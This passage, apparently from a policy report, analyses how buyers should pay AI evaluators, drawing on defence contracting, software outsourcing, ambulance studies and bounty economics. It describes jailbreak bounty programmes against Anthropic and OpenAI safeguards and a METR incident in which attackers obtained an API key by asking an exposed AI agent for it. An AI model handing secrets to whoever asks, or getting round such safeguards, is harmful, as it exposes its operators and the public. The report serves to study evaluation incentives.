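Private buyers can choose whichever form suits them. Bajari and Tadelis observed that private buyers in building tend to use fixed prices for simple projects and cost-plus for complex ones. Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis later studied whether these buyers should hold an auction or negotiate with one builder. That choice is connected to the choice of contract form, because bidders can compete on price only if the buyer has described the job well enough for them to price it. A buyer that can't yet say what an evaluation will involve has trouble with both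 an auction and a fixed price.

Software development is closer to AI evaluation, since the work is skilled, uncertain and hard for the client to inspect. Gopal and colleagues' *Contracts in Offshore Software Development* examined 93 projects by a leading Indian software company. Team size, a shortage of resources and uncertainty about what the client wanted helped explain which contract the two sides chose. That choice affected the company's profit.

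A later study of 100 projects, Gopal and Koka's *The role of contracts on quality and returns to quality* (2010), is evidence against the idea that cost reimbursement protects quality. It argues that software companies put better-trained people on fixed-price projects, because mistakes cost them most there, and that clients get better software as a result. Better quality was associated with higher profit margins only under fixed prices.

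The reason may not apply to evaluators. If a program doesn't work, the client complains and a software company on a fixed price has to fix it at its own expense. But a client won't send back a clean evaluation report unless a flaw it missed comes to light. Without the threat of rework, a fixed price gives an evaluator little reason to use its best people. Still, the study warns that a supplier may see work billed by the hour as a safe place for its weaker staff.

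Gopal and Koka's *The Asymmetric Benefits of Relational Governance*, a study of 105 projects, found that trust and flexible cooperation between client and supplier improved quality only under time-and-materials contracts, and improved the supplier's profit only under fixed-price contracts. A buyer that pays an evaluator by the hour might therefore gain from frequent contact with the team. But when the buyer is the AI company being evaluated, a close relationship could also make the evaluator reluctant to report bad news. None of the software studies tests this risk, because they all cover Indian suppliers that build products for clients.

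### Whose hours the buyer gets

The 20-week example illustrates the staffing problem. Suppose the evaluator bills a single rate of $12,000 a week. A senior team costs it $10,000 a week and a junior team $6,000, so sending the juniors raises its profit over 20 weeks from $40,000 to $120,000. If the juniors find flaws at half the usual rate, the detection rate falls from 86% to 63%, even though the timesheets are accurate and the buyer's bill is the same.

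Under a fixed price, the evaluator would gain the same $80,000 by sending juniors. A true cost-plus contract repays actual salaries, so the saving would go to the buyer, but the evaluator would still gain if it could use the senior team elsewhere. At a profit of $2,000 a week on another client's project, 20 weeks of their time would be worth $40,000. The temptation to send juniors is greatest when experts are scarce, as they are in AI evaluation, and a better-paid job becomes available halfway through. A buyer can reduce it by naming the key staff in the contract or agreeing a separate rate for each grade.

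An evaluator may also let a three-day task take five days when it has little other work, or charge one client for time spent on another's project. Audits can catch false timesheets, but an auditor would struggle to show that an unfamiliar test should have taken three days.

### Billing by the token

Evaluators now give much of their work to AI agents, and AI companies usually charge for those agents by the token. Per-token pricing is a form of time-and-materials contract and has similar weaknesses. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) describes a supplier that uses AI to do a job for a client who sees only the result. If the client pays by the token, the supplier gains from long-winded answers and needless reasoning. The supplier can also secretly use a cheaper model and keep the difference.

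Sreenivas and Larson propose paying the supplier a share *α* of the value of the result instead. In their model, quality rises with the number of tokens *x* but levels off:

quality = *M*(1 − exp(−*kx*))

Here *M* is the best the model can do and *k* is how quickly it gets there. The detection curve in the 20-week example has the same shape. If each token costs the supplier *c*, measured relative to the value of the job, it will choose

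*x* = (1/*k*) ln(*αMk*/*c*)

The supplier spends nothing if its share is below *c*/(*Mk*). If that threshold is 4%, the client does best by giving the supplier 20%, the square root of 0.04, and gets 80% of the quality the AI model could reach. A 50% share would raise that to 92%, but the extra quality would be worth less to the client than the extra share it gave up. When the supplier can choose between two AI models, it usually picks the cheaper one until its share is large enough, then switches to the better one. Sreenivas and Larson fitted their contract model to open-weight AI models on mathematics and general knowledge questions. Simple learning programs playing the client and the supplier settled close to the predicted contract.

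The proposal works only if the client can grade the result. A mathematics answer is right or wrong, but the buyer of an evaluation can't grade a report that lists no flaws without knowing which flaws the model has.

*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies contracts that let the client start with a cheap, rough check and then decide whether to pay for a thorough one. One of its examples resembles AI evaluation. Good work costs the supplier 1 and is worth 2 to the client, but the rough check reveals nothing and a thorough check costs 1. The client can't get good work without buying the thorough check, and paying for both uses up the whole benefit. A clean evaluation report also reveals little about how carefully the evaluator tested, so a buyer could spend much of what it gains from careful testing on verifying that care.

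How the buyer pays for tokens determines who keeps the saving when the evaluator reads transcripts with a cheaper model. The buyer keeps it when reimbursing the evaluator's actual bills, while the evaluator keeps it under an agreed rate per token. Neither arrangement rewards the evaluator for noticing that the cheaper model has misread a transcript.

### METR's stolen credits

A theft at METR shows how little a usage record can reveal. METR (2026) disclosed in August that in March attackers had stolen a key to its account with an AI company and used it for three weeks. One of its researchers had been running AI agents on a personal cloud server, behind a login page that silently failed. The attackers found the server and asked an agent for the key. They used about $600,000 worth of model credits, which the AI company had given METR for free. That is 1.5 times what METR used in its whole investigation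 of the Hugging Face attack. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information.

METR gives several reasons for not noticing sooner. Its evaluations often use huge numbers of tokens and produce odd error messages, so neither looked unusual. Its internal dashboard didn't show everyone which requests had hit the account's usage limits. METR wasn't paying for the tokens, so it had no natural spending ceiling, and it couldn't set a limit on that key. It has since added spending alerts where possible and begun to monitor for unusual use.

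METR reported the theft itself and did not pass the stolen use off as testing. But for three weeks, despite its experience as an evaluator, it could not tell from its own records that much of its computing was not being used for evaluation. An outside buyer who saw only a monthly total would have had even less chance of noticing. Anyone who measured testing effort by tokens would have counted $600,000 of stolen computing as METR's work. The theft also illustrates what can happen when the cost share is 0. People watch their own money more closely than somebody else's, so a buyer that reimburses all computing may have to monitor the spending itself.

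### What the extra money buys

The French estimates give a rough idea of the price of reimbursement. If cost-plus made evaluation more expensive by as much as it did French transport, the full 20 weeks would cost $8,000 to $28,000 more than the planned $240,000. The buyer would also need someone to check the accounts. But the evaluator would no longer gain $120,000 by stopping at 8 weeks. If it therefore did all the planned work with normal care, it would be 6.3 percentage points less likely to miss a serious flaw. Leaving aside the cost of checking the accounts, reimbursement would be worth the money if a missed flaw cost the buyer and the public more than about $130,000 to $440,000, which is small compared with the harm a dangerous AI model could do.

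The calculation assumes that the team works with normal care, but reimbursement does not reward care. If an inattentive team finds no more in 20 weeks than a careful team would in 8, the buyer gains nothing for the extra cost. A team that found flaws at 70% of the normal rate would still be worth paying for the full 20 weeks, because it would find 75% of serious flaws, compared with 55% for a careful team that stopped after 8 weeks.

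## Do incentive fees and award fees buy quality that is hard to measure?

Reimbursing costs does not reward careful work, so a buyer may want to add an incentive fee, set by formula, or an award fee, set by judgement. Formulas work best on things that are easy to count, such as dollars and days. Award fees are meant for things that are hard to count, but the Pentagon has often paid most of the available fee regardless of the result.

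### Working through an incentive contract

The target cost in a fixed-price incentive contract should be the most likely cost, with a saving and an overrun equally probable. In the 20-week example, the target cost of $200,000 and target profit of $40,000 add up to a target price of $240,000. The two sides also agree on a formula for sharing savings and overruns, here an equal split, and a ceiling price, which is the most the buyer will pay.

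According to GAO, the Pentagon usually starts with an equal split and a ceiling of 120% of the target cost. The profit in the example is so large that this ceiling would be no higher than the target price, so the example uses a ceiling of 130%, or $260,000.

| Weeks worked | Cost | Buyer pays | Evaluator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | $80,000 | $180,000 | $100,000 |
| 20 | $200,000 | $240,000 | $40,000 |
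| 24 | $240,000 | $260,000 | $20,000 |
| 26 | $260,000 | $260,000 | $0 |
| 30 | $300,000 | $260,000 | −$40,000 |

Above the target, the buyer pays half of each extra dollar until its bill reaches the ceiling. That happens when

cost = target cost + (ceiling price − target price) / buyer's share

In this example, the evaluator's share of each additional dollar of cost rises from one half to 1 once costs pass $200,000 + $20,000/0.5 = $240,000, the cost of 24 weeks. If the evaluator notices something strange in week 23, it will have to pay for most of the follow-up itself.

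The cost-plus version, which has a minimum fee instead of a ceiling price, suits open-ended testing better. With a minimum of $20,000, the buyer would pay the whole cost of any work after week 24.

The formula can also treat savings and overruns differently. GAO's *Defense Contracting* (2017) lists an Air Force missile contract under which the contractor kept 75% of any saving but bore only 50% of any overrun. The buyer of an evaluation would want the evaluator to keep a smaller share of savings than it bears of overruns. If the evaluator kept 10% of savings, stopping at 8 weeks would earn it an extra $12,000 instead of $60,000.

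Two Navy ship repair contracts on the same list went further. The contractor earned its full fee if the cost came in between 10% below the target and 6% above it, and lost 50 cents for every dollar above or below that range. On those terms, an evaluator that stopped at 8 weeks would be $100,000 below the range and lose its entire $40,000 fee. It could still collect the full fee for 18 weeks of careless work.

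### Do sharing formulas reduce overruns?

The US evidence is mixed. Of the 62 fixed-price incentive contracts with final prices in GAO's *Incentive Contracts* (1987), two hit their target price, 33 went over it and 27 came in under it. None of the six purchasing offices exceeded its combined target by more than 1.76%. But GAO found no relationship between the sharing ratio and whether a contract met its target, which is odd if contractors respond strongly to the share of costs they bear.

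In 2005, GAO looked at 27 contracts that had only incentive fees. Officials reported that 52% had exceeded or would exceed their target price. A Navy transport ship was heading for an overrun of at least 139%. GAO also cited research going back to the 1960s, some of it from Harvard and the RAND Corporation, that concluded these fees did not make contractors more efficient. One reason was that contractors often cared more about winning future work than about extra profit on the current job.

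The results in GAO's 2017 review were better. Officials expected 15 of 21 contracts and orders to cost less than their targets, and expected overall costs to be about 5% below target. However, the sample was not representative, and it left out jobs that took longer than five years, as many ship and satellite jobs do.

None of these figures show what the same work would have cost under another contract. They also depend on how generous the target was. The Army had been buying Patriot missiles at a fixed price, and the manufacturer's costs kept coming in 8% to 15% below the negotiated figure. When the Army switched to incentive contracts, it used this history to negotiate prices $860 million below the manufacturer's first proposals. Early figures suggested that the first of the new contracts might overrun. An overrun would look worse than the old contracts' underruns, although the Army may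 have got a better deal.

An AI evaluator could likewise ask for 20 weeks when it needed 15, and share the "saving" with the buyer. But an incentive contract at least shows the buyer what the work cost, which would help it budget realistically for the next evaluation.

The Pentagon finally completed an assessment of its fixed-price incentive contracts in August 2022, according to GAO.

The 1987 finding is a reason to doubt the earlier estimate that halving an evaluator's cost share would add about seven weeks of testing, because real evaluators may respond less to money than the one in the example. But an evaluator can cut its work short far more easily than a shipbuilder can.

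### The Pentagon's award fees

GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005) is the fullest study of award fees. GAO randomly sampled 93 of 597 contracts that had award or incentive fees and were active between 1999 and 2003. The Pentagon committed $157 billion through such contracts in those years.

Under an award-fee contract, a board of officials usually assesses the contractor every six months and recommends a payment. A more senior official, usually from outside the programme, makes the final decision. GAO estimated that the typical contract had paid 90% of the available fee and that payments totalled $8 billion. Contractors got 70% or less of the fee in only 9% of assessment periods, and nothing in 1%.

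When officials withheld money, they often offered it again. About half of award-fee contracts used "rollover", which moves unearned fees into a later period. Contractors got at least a second chance at an estimated $669 million. The Joint Strike Fighter programme, which developed the F-35, rolled over all the fees its contractors failed to earn. It used some of the money to encourage them to track their awards to small businesses.

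Four troubled programmes paid their main contractors $1.7 billion in award fees:

| Programme | Rise in development cost | Delay | Award fee paid | Share of available fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 41% | 33 months | $203 million | 85% |
| F/A-22 fighter | 47% | 27 months | $849 million | 91% |
| Joint Strike Fighter | 30% | 11 months | $494 million | 100% |
| SBIRS High satellites | 99.5% | More than 12 months | $160 million | 74% |

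The 100% for the Joint Strike Fighter reflects rollover, which let the contractor still earn fees it had missed. The Pentagon cancelled the Comanche in 2004.

A contractor can do good work on a programme with an unrealistic budget, so paying a high fee despite an overrun isn't necessarily a mistake. But the criteria for award fees often had little to do with results. On one Navy shipbuilding contract, half the award fee, or $28 million, depended on management matters such as how responsive the contractor was, how accurate its proposals were and whether it supplied data on time. Research cited by GAO found that many board members assumed the contractor should get the full fee unless they could point to something it had done badly.

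Poor administration does not seem to explain the problem. An estimated 91% of award-fee contracts assigned people to monitor particular areas of performance, and 88% had trained board members. Officials thought that award and incentive fees had improved performance on 77% of contracts, and often mentioned getting more attention from the contractor's managers. An AI company could just as easily assume that an evaluator is thorough because it is helpful.

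The contractor for the Airborne Laser, a missile defence project, had been paid 95% of the available award fee despite delays and rising costs. In 2002, officials rewrote the plan so that the fee depended on a successful demonstration by the end of 2004. The contractor missed the deadline and got none of the $73.6 million on offer. In another missile defence programme, the contractor would earn $25 million if one of the first two test flights succeeded, but would owe the government a $15 million credit if the missile missed.

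An AI company can't check an evaluation with anything like a test flight. But some military buyers have dealt with hidden defects by making part of the payment recoverable. A nuclear missile programme could take back award fees if it later discovered deficiencies. The Air Force paid a satellite maker for the time its satellite worked in orbit and could reclaim money if the satellite failed too soon. An AI company could write a similar clause for flaws discovered after release, but the clause would penalise only evaluators whose mistakes someone else happened to find.

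### What the reforms changed

In 2009, the US government banned award fees for unsatisfactory work and stopped agencies from rolling unearned fees over into later evaluation periods. It also told agencies to link award fees to cost, schedule and technical results, and required them to collect data on whether the fees worked. In 2011, the Pentagon told its buyers to use objective criteria wherever possible, and spending shifted from award-fee contracts to incentive contracts.

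GAO returned to the subject in 2017 and examined nine contracts that had only award fees. All nine banned rollover, and GAO found no fees paid for unsatisfactory work. On the eight contracts it could measure, contractors still earned 90% of the available money. The contractors may have deserved that money, but several of these contracts covered services whose quality is hard to judge, including weapons testing. The Pentagon had also stopped regularly collecting data on fees in 2015, partly because nobody was using it.

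The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Oversight of Cost-Plus-Award-Fee Contracts* (2024) is more encouraging about individual payments. Officials generally supervised contractors properly and could justify the fees on 24 of 27 contracts. On the other three, they overpaid by at least $872,309 and made an improper payment of almost $2 million. But officials broke administrative rules on 21 of the 27. The DoD also lacked reliable figures for how many award-fee contracts it had and what it had paid under them, and after two decades of criticism it still could not tell whether award fees worked.

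In 2013, NASA's inspector general warned that the agency's approach encouraged the belief that it would overlook delays and overspending if a mission produced good scientific data (The Washington Times, 2013). The inspector general also found that officials had miscalculated interim payments on more than half the contracts reviewed because the formulas were too complicated. NASA replied that the inspector general had misunderstood the process. A panel judging AI evaluations might similarly overlook shallow testing and give a full fee because of one spectacular finding.

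### Ambulances in Stockholm

The best evidence on contracts that cover only part of quality comes from Stockholm, where both private companies and a public provider run ambulances. *The Quality and Efficiency of Public and Private Firms* (Knutsson and Tyrefors, 2022) uses data on about 1.1 million ambulance trips between 2009 and 2016.

Private companies won five-year ambulance contracts at auction and received a largely fixed annual payment. The county could fine them if crews were not ready to leave within 90 seconds of an emergency call, or if an ambulance lacked the required staff. It also monitored how quickly crews reached patients, but did not tie any payment to whether patients lived.

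Patients couldn't choose their ambulance, because the dispatcher normally sent the nearest one available, whoever owned it. Private and public ambulances had different home areas, so Knutsson and Tyrefors compared patients who called from the same small patch of the county, about 190 metres by 140. Within a patch, chance largely determined which ambulance was free and closest. Patients who got private ambulances were also very similar to those who got public ones. The two groups differed significantly on only two of 36 characteristics recorded in advance, about as many as chance alone would produce.

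Private crews responded 8 seconds faster and reached patients about a minute sooner. But their patients' death rate was 0.1 percentage points higher within a day and 0.42 points higher within three years. The average three-year death rate was 31%. The increase amounts to about 420 extra deaths for each year of private service.

Private crews were more likely to record a vague diagnosis and less likely to identify heart disease or stroke. They left 32% more patients at home, and the extra deaths were mainly among patients not taken to hospital. The two kinds of crew did equally well with cardiac arrest, which is hard to miss.

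The companies earned nothing extra by leaving patients at home. Knutsson and Tyrefors think the cause was cheaper staffing, with longer hours, more temporary workers and less training. This explanation is weaker than the finding on deaths, because some of the staffing evidence comes from newspapers and unions, and some of the differences in staff quality are statistically uncertain. Private ambulances saved the county up to €6.2 million a year, but the most cautious estimate of the harm to patients was about €10 million.

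The study compares owners, not payment terms, so it can't show that fines for slowness caused the poor diagnoses. Its findings fit Holmstrom and Milgrom's prediction that incentives for measured tasks will draw effort away from unmeasured ones. Stockholm has since tightened its requirements, and a project described in IFN's *Procure Better* is examining whether better contracts can solve the problem.

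The crews' work is more like AI evaluation than building aircraft is. A crew that leaves a patient at home has in effect issued a clean report. An evaluation company that relied on tired or inexperienced staff might also deliver on time and find the obvious flaws but miss the subtle ones, without anyone deciding to be less thorough.

### Highways and fighter jets

Incentives can work very well when the buyer mainly wants something it can measure. *Procurement Contracting With Time Incentives* (Lewis and Bajari, 2011) studied highway projects in California between 2003 and 2008. Slow roadworks delay drivers, so the state awarded some contracts by a scoring system that rewarded builders for finishing sooner. These projects took 30% to 40% less time than similar ones under standard contracts, and the benefit to drivers exceeded the extra cost to the state.

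Uncertainty weakens the design even there. Gao, Zhang and Zhao point out in *Uncertainty in Procurement Contracting with Time Incentives* that builders may not finish on the date they promised in their bid. They estimate that charging builders rent for the lanes they close would have cut the total cost to society by another 43%.

The buyer also has to set demanding terms, even when performance is as easy to measure as a delivery date. Lockheed Martin delivered 110 F-35s in 2024, all of them late, by an average of 238 days, according to Forecast International's *A Sobering Report on the DoD's Largest Weapons Program* (2025). The programme had paid its contractors hundreds of millions of dollars in fees meant to improve punctuality, but these did little to make Lockheed deliver on time. GAO found that Lockheed could deliver a plane up to 60 days late and still earn part of the fee.

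### Bonuses in an AI evaluation

An AI company with a release date may want to pay a bonus for speed, but that bonus can undo much of the benefit of reimbursing the evaluator's costs. Suppose the buyer in the 20-week example reimburses costs and adds $5,000 for each week the evaluator finishes early. Another week of testing then costs the evaluator $5,000 in lost bonus, the same amount it would pay if it bore half its costs. It would therefore stop at about week 15 instead of week 20, and the detection rate would fall from 86% to 78%.

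Other easily counted targets are poor substitutes for depth. AI agents can write hundreds of pages overnight, so a fee for report length would buy very little. A fee for the number of tests would favour easy tests over inventive ones. Benchmark coverage is a more useful target because it stops an evaluator from ignoring a whole category of risk. But with a fixed computing budget, running twice as many benchmarks leaves half as much compute for elicitation on each.

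Even a sensible milestone can reward the wrong thing. GAO's 2017 review describes a Navy contractor that earned $479,203 for holding its first design review on time. The Navy spent $98.5 million on the contract and never got the system it wanted. An evaluator paid for delivering its test plan or interim report on schedule might similarly earn its fee even if its testing is poor.

Adding more measures helps only if the evaluator can't offset a weak score on one with strong scores on the others. Under a Navy software contract that combined several scores into one, the contractor averaged 38 out of 100 in one area but scored 76 overall, and it lost only about $65,000. One contractor told GAO it saw technical bonuses as a chance to "make up" what it had lost on cost.

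Several other Navy contracts were stricter. Under these, a contractor that missed the technical standard could lose its entire reward for saving money. A buyer could similarly let an evaluator keep savings only if its work passed a review, but it would still need reviewers who could recognise careful testing.

### Who should judge an award fee?

If the AI company under test sets the fee, it may reward the wrong qualities. Its staff will notice whether the evaluator was punctual, easy to work with and willing to soften the wording of its report, but they may find it harder to notice an attack the evaluator never tried. Even if the contract forbade payment for favourable findings, the company could still give an evaluator that had embarrassed it a lower mark for "communication".

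A panel of outside experts would be better placed to reward care, provided it had access to the evaluator's working papers. The panel would need the original test plan and a dated record of changes to see whether the evaluator followed up on surprising results. Logs of failed attempts would show how widely the evaluator had searched, and results at several computing budgets would show whether scores were still rising when it stopped. The panel should choose a sample of transcripts itself and compare them with the evaluator's notes, since an evaluator would pick its best work. The panel would also need to know which staff did the work and for how long.

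The AI company would have to disclose any access it refused or delayed, so that the panel wouldn't blame the evaluator for gaps it couldn't avoid. Earlier drafts would show whether the company had asked for changes to the findings. If possible, the panel should set the fee before it learns the report's main conclusion, because otherwise it may take a serious finding as proof that the evaluator worked hard.

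Even a good panel may have only a modest effect on effort. Suppose it gives careful work 95% of a $40,000 award fee and careless work 75%. Careful work then earns the evaluator only $8,000 more. In the earlier staffing example, an evaluator could make $40,000 by moving its senior team to another client for 20 weeks. To outweigh that, the buyer would need to offer a fee of more than $200,000 or find a panel much better at telling careful work from careless work. The Pentagon's award fees rarely exceeded 15% of a contract's value, which would be $36,000 here.

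Hiring two specialists for a week each to serve on the panel would also cost about $20,000, half the fee they were deciding. This would be easier to justify for a test of a major new model than for a routine test. The buyer could make the panel's task easier by tying part of the fee to whether the evaluator finds flaws the buyer has planted. It could also have the panel start from zero and justify each payment in writing, to avoid the Pentagon's habit of starting from the full fee.

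Suitable judges may also be hard to find. AI evaluation is a small field, and many of the people qualified to sit on a panel will have worked with the evaluator, hope to work for it, or compete with it.

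## Should red-teamers be paid for what they find?

A buyer that can't judge how carefully an evaluator searched may still be able to judge what the evaluator found. If a red-teamer gets past a model's safeguards, the buyer can repeat the attack to check that it works. A bounty pays only for valid findings, so the buyer doesn't need timesheets or a panel of experts. But many people in AI evaluation think evaluators should never accept pay that depends on their findings.

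### Three ways to tie pay to findings

An AI company could pay an evaluator more for a clean report, but this would give the evaluator a reason to overlook flaws or leave them out. Paying for each valid flaw would instead encourage the evaluator to look for them. The company could also wait until it learns whether the system has a serious flaw, and pay only if the evaluator's verdict was correct.

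The AI Evaluator Forum letter rules out any reward "contingent on the evaluator's findings", which includes bounties. This condition was presumably meant mainly to stop companies paying for clean reports, but there is a case for applying it to bounties too. An evaluator paid for each flaw gains by exaggerating, so readers might discount its warnings, much as they would discount a clean report that the company had paid extra for.

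On a narrower reading, the condition forbids only rewards that make an evaluator more lenient toward the company. The signatories list it next to their bans on ownership and other business ties, which also guard against leniency, whereas a bounty pays evaluators for finding problems. At least two of the signatories have also supported bounties. Miles Brundage was the lead author of a 2020 paper that argued for them. According to Rethink Priorities' 2023 report *AI Safety Bounties*, Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, thought that avoiding bad incentives was one of their largest benefits.

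Under either reading, the condition applies only to organisations that embed evaluators in AI companies, so a company could follow it fully and still run a bounty programme for everyone else. This division makes some sense, because the company can check a flaw that a bounty hunter reports, while outsiders mostly have to trust an embedded evaluator's overall judgement.

### What a bounty would have to pay

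A searcher on a bounty pays for its own time, as an evaluator on a fixed price does. If it cares only about money and decides in advance how long to work, it will therefore do all 20 weeks in the example only for a prize of about $3.7 million, which is what finding a flaw had to be worth to the fixed-price evaluator. For any given week, the prize has to be at least

prize = weekly cost / (chance of a flaw × chance that the week finds it)

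For the 20th week, the prize has to be $10,000 / (0.2 × 0.0135), or about $3.7 million. If only one model in 50 has a flaw, instead of one in five, the prize has to be ten times as large, about $37 million.

If a searcher works all 20 weeks, the buyer's average payout is about $640,000 in both cases. The searcher has a 17% chance of winning $3.7 million in one case and a 1.7% chance of winning $37 million in the other. The averages match because rarer flaws raise the prize and reduce the number of winners by the same factor.

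That average is still well above the $240,000 contract price. The prize has to make searching in the 20th week worthwhile, but the searcher can also win it in the first week, when they are about seven times as likely to find the flaw. If the buyer could afford only $240,000 on average, it would have to set the prize at $1.7 million in the one-in-five case, and the searcher would stop after about 12 weeks.

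Rare flaws also make the work financially risky. By the end of the 20 weeks, the searcher has spent $200,000 of its own money. If one model in 50 has a flaw, the searcher has a 98% chance of getting nothing back. An evaluator that did ten such jobs would have an 84% chance of winning no prize and losing $2 million. A large company might accept that risk for the average profit, but a small nonprofit would probably run out of money first.

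Evaluators who care about more than money need a smaller prize. If finding a flaw were already worth $1.1 million to the evaluator, as in the earlier example, a prize of $2.6 million would be enough in the one-in-five case.

A bounty could be smaller still if the buyer also reimbursed the evaluator's costs, because it would then only have to reward care. In the earlier staffing example, an evaluator could earn $40,000 by moving its senior team to another client and sending juniors instead, which cut the detection rate from 86% to 63%. A bounty of about $860,000 would cancel out that gain and would cost the buyer about $150,000 on average. If only one model in 50 had a flaw, the bounty would have to be $8.6 million. Under a literal reading of the Forum's condition, an organisation couldn't accept either bounty.

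Even the largest prizes proposed for AI safety are small compared with these figures. Rethink Priorities suggested paying up to $1 million for showing that a model has dangerous capabilities that its existing testers had not found. In the example, $1 million would pay for about seven weeks of searching if one model in five had a flaw. If one in 50 did, even the first week of searching wouldn't be worthwhile.

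### Why correct verdicts cost so much more

Unlike a bounty, paying for correct verdicts also rewards an evaluator that tests a safe model carefully and reports no serious flaw, so it seems fairer. But when flaws are rare, an evaluator can usually earn the payment by reporting no serious flaw without testing. In the example, that report would be right 80% of the time if one model in five had a flaw, and 98% if one in 50 did.

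The 20th week of testing corrects a wrong verdict only when it finds the flaw. The reward for a correct verdict therefore has to be as large as the bounty, but the buyer pays it almost every time.

| | One model in 5 has a flaw | One model in 50 has a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Reward needed for the 20th week | $3.7 million | $37 million |
| Chance that the buyer pays a bounty | 17% | 1.7% |
| Average cost of the bounty | $640,000 | $640,000 |
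| Chance that the buyer pays for a correct verdict | 97% | 99.7% |
| Average cost of paying for correct verdicts | $3.6 million | $37 million |

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a general version of this result. They consider a person who checks an AI system's answers, for example while labelling data. The AI is wrong with probability *p*. If the person puts in effort *e*, they catch an error with probability *q*(*e*), so the final answer is right with probability

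1 − *p*(1 − *q*(*e*))

Suppose the buyer pays *R* for each right answer, and effort costs the person *c*(*e*). A little more effort raises their expected pay by *Rpq*′(*e*), so they will keep checking only if

*R* ≥ *c*′(*e*) / (*pq*′(*e*))

If AI errors become ten times rarer, the reward for a right answer, *R*, has to be ten times larger, and the buyer still pays it for nearly every answer. Yin and colleagues show that when payment rises linearly with the number of right answers, the expected payment must be at least *C*/*p*, where *p* is the AI's error rate and *C* depends on how much effort the buyer wants.

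More elaborate rules can slow this growth but not stop it. Yin and colleagues let the payment depend in any way on which answers were right, as long as more right answers never reduce it. This includes random spot checks, bonuses for high overall accuracy and comparisons with other workers. The expected payment must still grow at least as fast as log(1/*p*), and faster if the worker dislikes risk. When the error rate *p* falls from one in five to one in 50, the logarithm rises by a factor of about 2.4, compared with a factor of ten under the simple rule.

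This result does not apply to a bounty, because a bounty depends on what the evaluator reported as well as on whether the report was right. A correct report of "no serious flaw" earns nothing. In the model of Yin and colleagues, a right answer earns the same whether the person caught an error or there was none to catch. Their own remedy is to plant errors on purpose.

Buyers could also fine evaluators for wrong verdicts, though this doesn't suit AI evaluation well. The model excludes fines because it doesn't allow negative payments. A fine of $3.7 million would give the evaluator in the one-in-five case the same reason to work the 20th week, and the average fine would be only $100,000, which the buyer could add to the fee. But a small evaluator couldn't pay $3.7 million, so the threat would have little effect.

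The other option is to judge work in very large batches. The general result is proved for a single payment rule that has to work however rare errors become. A buyer that knew the error rate could choose a rule to fit it, for example by paying a large sum only if several hundred answers in a row were right. That might be practical for labelling images, but an AI evaluator may finish only a few jobs a year.

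The buyer also has to learn which verdicts were right. It can pay a bounty once it has checked the reported flaw, but it can't pay for a correct clean report until it knows that there was no flaw to find, which may take years to become clear, if it ever does.

The theory applies more directly to the people inside an evaluation team who check what AI agents have written about transcripts. If the agents misread one transcript in 100, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99% of the time. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, the Wharton professors whose earlier result Yin and colleagues generalise, call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, they find that an organisation might rationally prefer a less reliable AI system because it keeps people alert. The organisation would do better with a system that is predictably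 good at some tasks and bad at others, so that people know where to look for errors.

### AI prizes in 2025 and 2026

Most AI safety prizes that companies have offered are for a "universal jailbreak", a single technique that gets a model to answer a range of forbidden questions. The best public data come from two tests of Anthropic's classifiers, automated filters that block dangerous requests and answers.

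Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months attacking a prototype. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one. The prototype was impractical, though, because it refused too many harmless requests and used a lot of computing power.

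In February 2025, Anthropic opened an improved version to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Nearly 14,000 people tried it, but only 339 got past one or more questions, and they spent a combined 3,700 hours or so on it. Four participants, one of them a team, got through all eight. Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak and another had found a borderline one. It had announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000, but paid $55,000 in total so that all four would get something.

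The participants earned $55,000 in total, or $13,750 for each of their four successes, only one of which was clearly a universal jailbreak. The hourly cost was very low, because the 339 participants worked 3,700 hours and earned an average of about $15 an hour. The 20-week example pays $10,000 a week, which is $250 an hour for a 40-hour week. At that rate, the same 3,700 hours would have cost $925,000.

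The comparison makes the bounty look better than it is, because many participants were probably less skilled than a professional evaluator. They also got instant feedback from an automated grader, which a real attacker wouldn't have, and spent only about 11 hours each on average. A crowd like this brings many different ideas, but it may not produce an attack that takes one team three months to develop.

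People were already attacking the system without pay when Anthropic announced the prizes, two days after the test began, so money was not the only motive. Some of them may have wanted recognition or a job, or just enjoyed the puzzle.

Prizes have since risen. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced rewards of up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an unreleased version of the filters. The company's current programme, described in its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information about biological threats, and gives participants free use of a model for testing.

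OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got answers to ten questions about biology and chemistry, and $10,000 to the first team that managed it with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the top prize at $25,000 but cut the number of questions to five. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) doubled the prize to $50,000 and made the programme permanent and private. OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether anyone had won the earlier prizes, so the increase could mean that the safeguards had become harder to beat or that $25,000 had attracted too little work.

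If a week of searching costs $10,000, even a $50,000 prize covers it only if the searcher has at least a one-in-five chance of winning that week. In the February 2025 test, producing one universal jailbreak took the equivalent of more than 90 working weeks. Professional evaluators could not live on prizes like these, so the programmes depend on people with other income or other reasons to take part.

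### Why software bounties work better

Software companies have paid bounties for security flaws for much longer, and the practice has spread. Rethink Priorities estimates that these programmes attract roughly one participant for every $50 of prize money. By 2022, the top 22 hackers on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for many companies, had each earned more than $1 million. Google paid $17 million in 2025, according to SecurityWeek.

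Software bounty hunters face better odds than people looking for universal jailbreaks. Ordinary software contains many flaws, and thousands of companies use it, so a skilled hunter who finds nothing in one program can move on to the next. Only a few companies pay for universal jailbreaks, and each may have very few to find. The 20-week example shows how much the odds worsen when flaws are rare.

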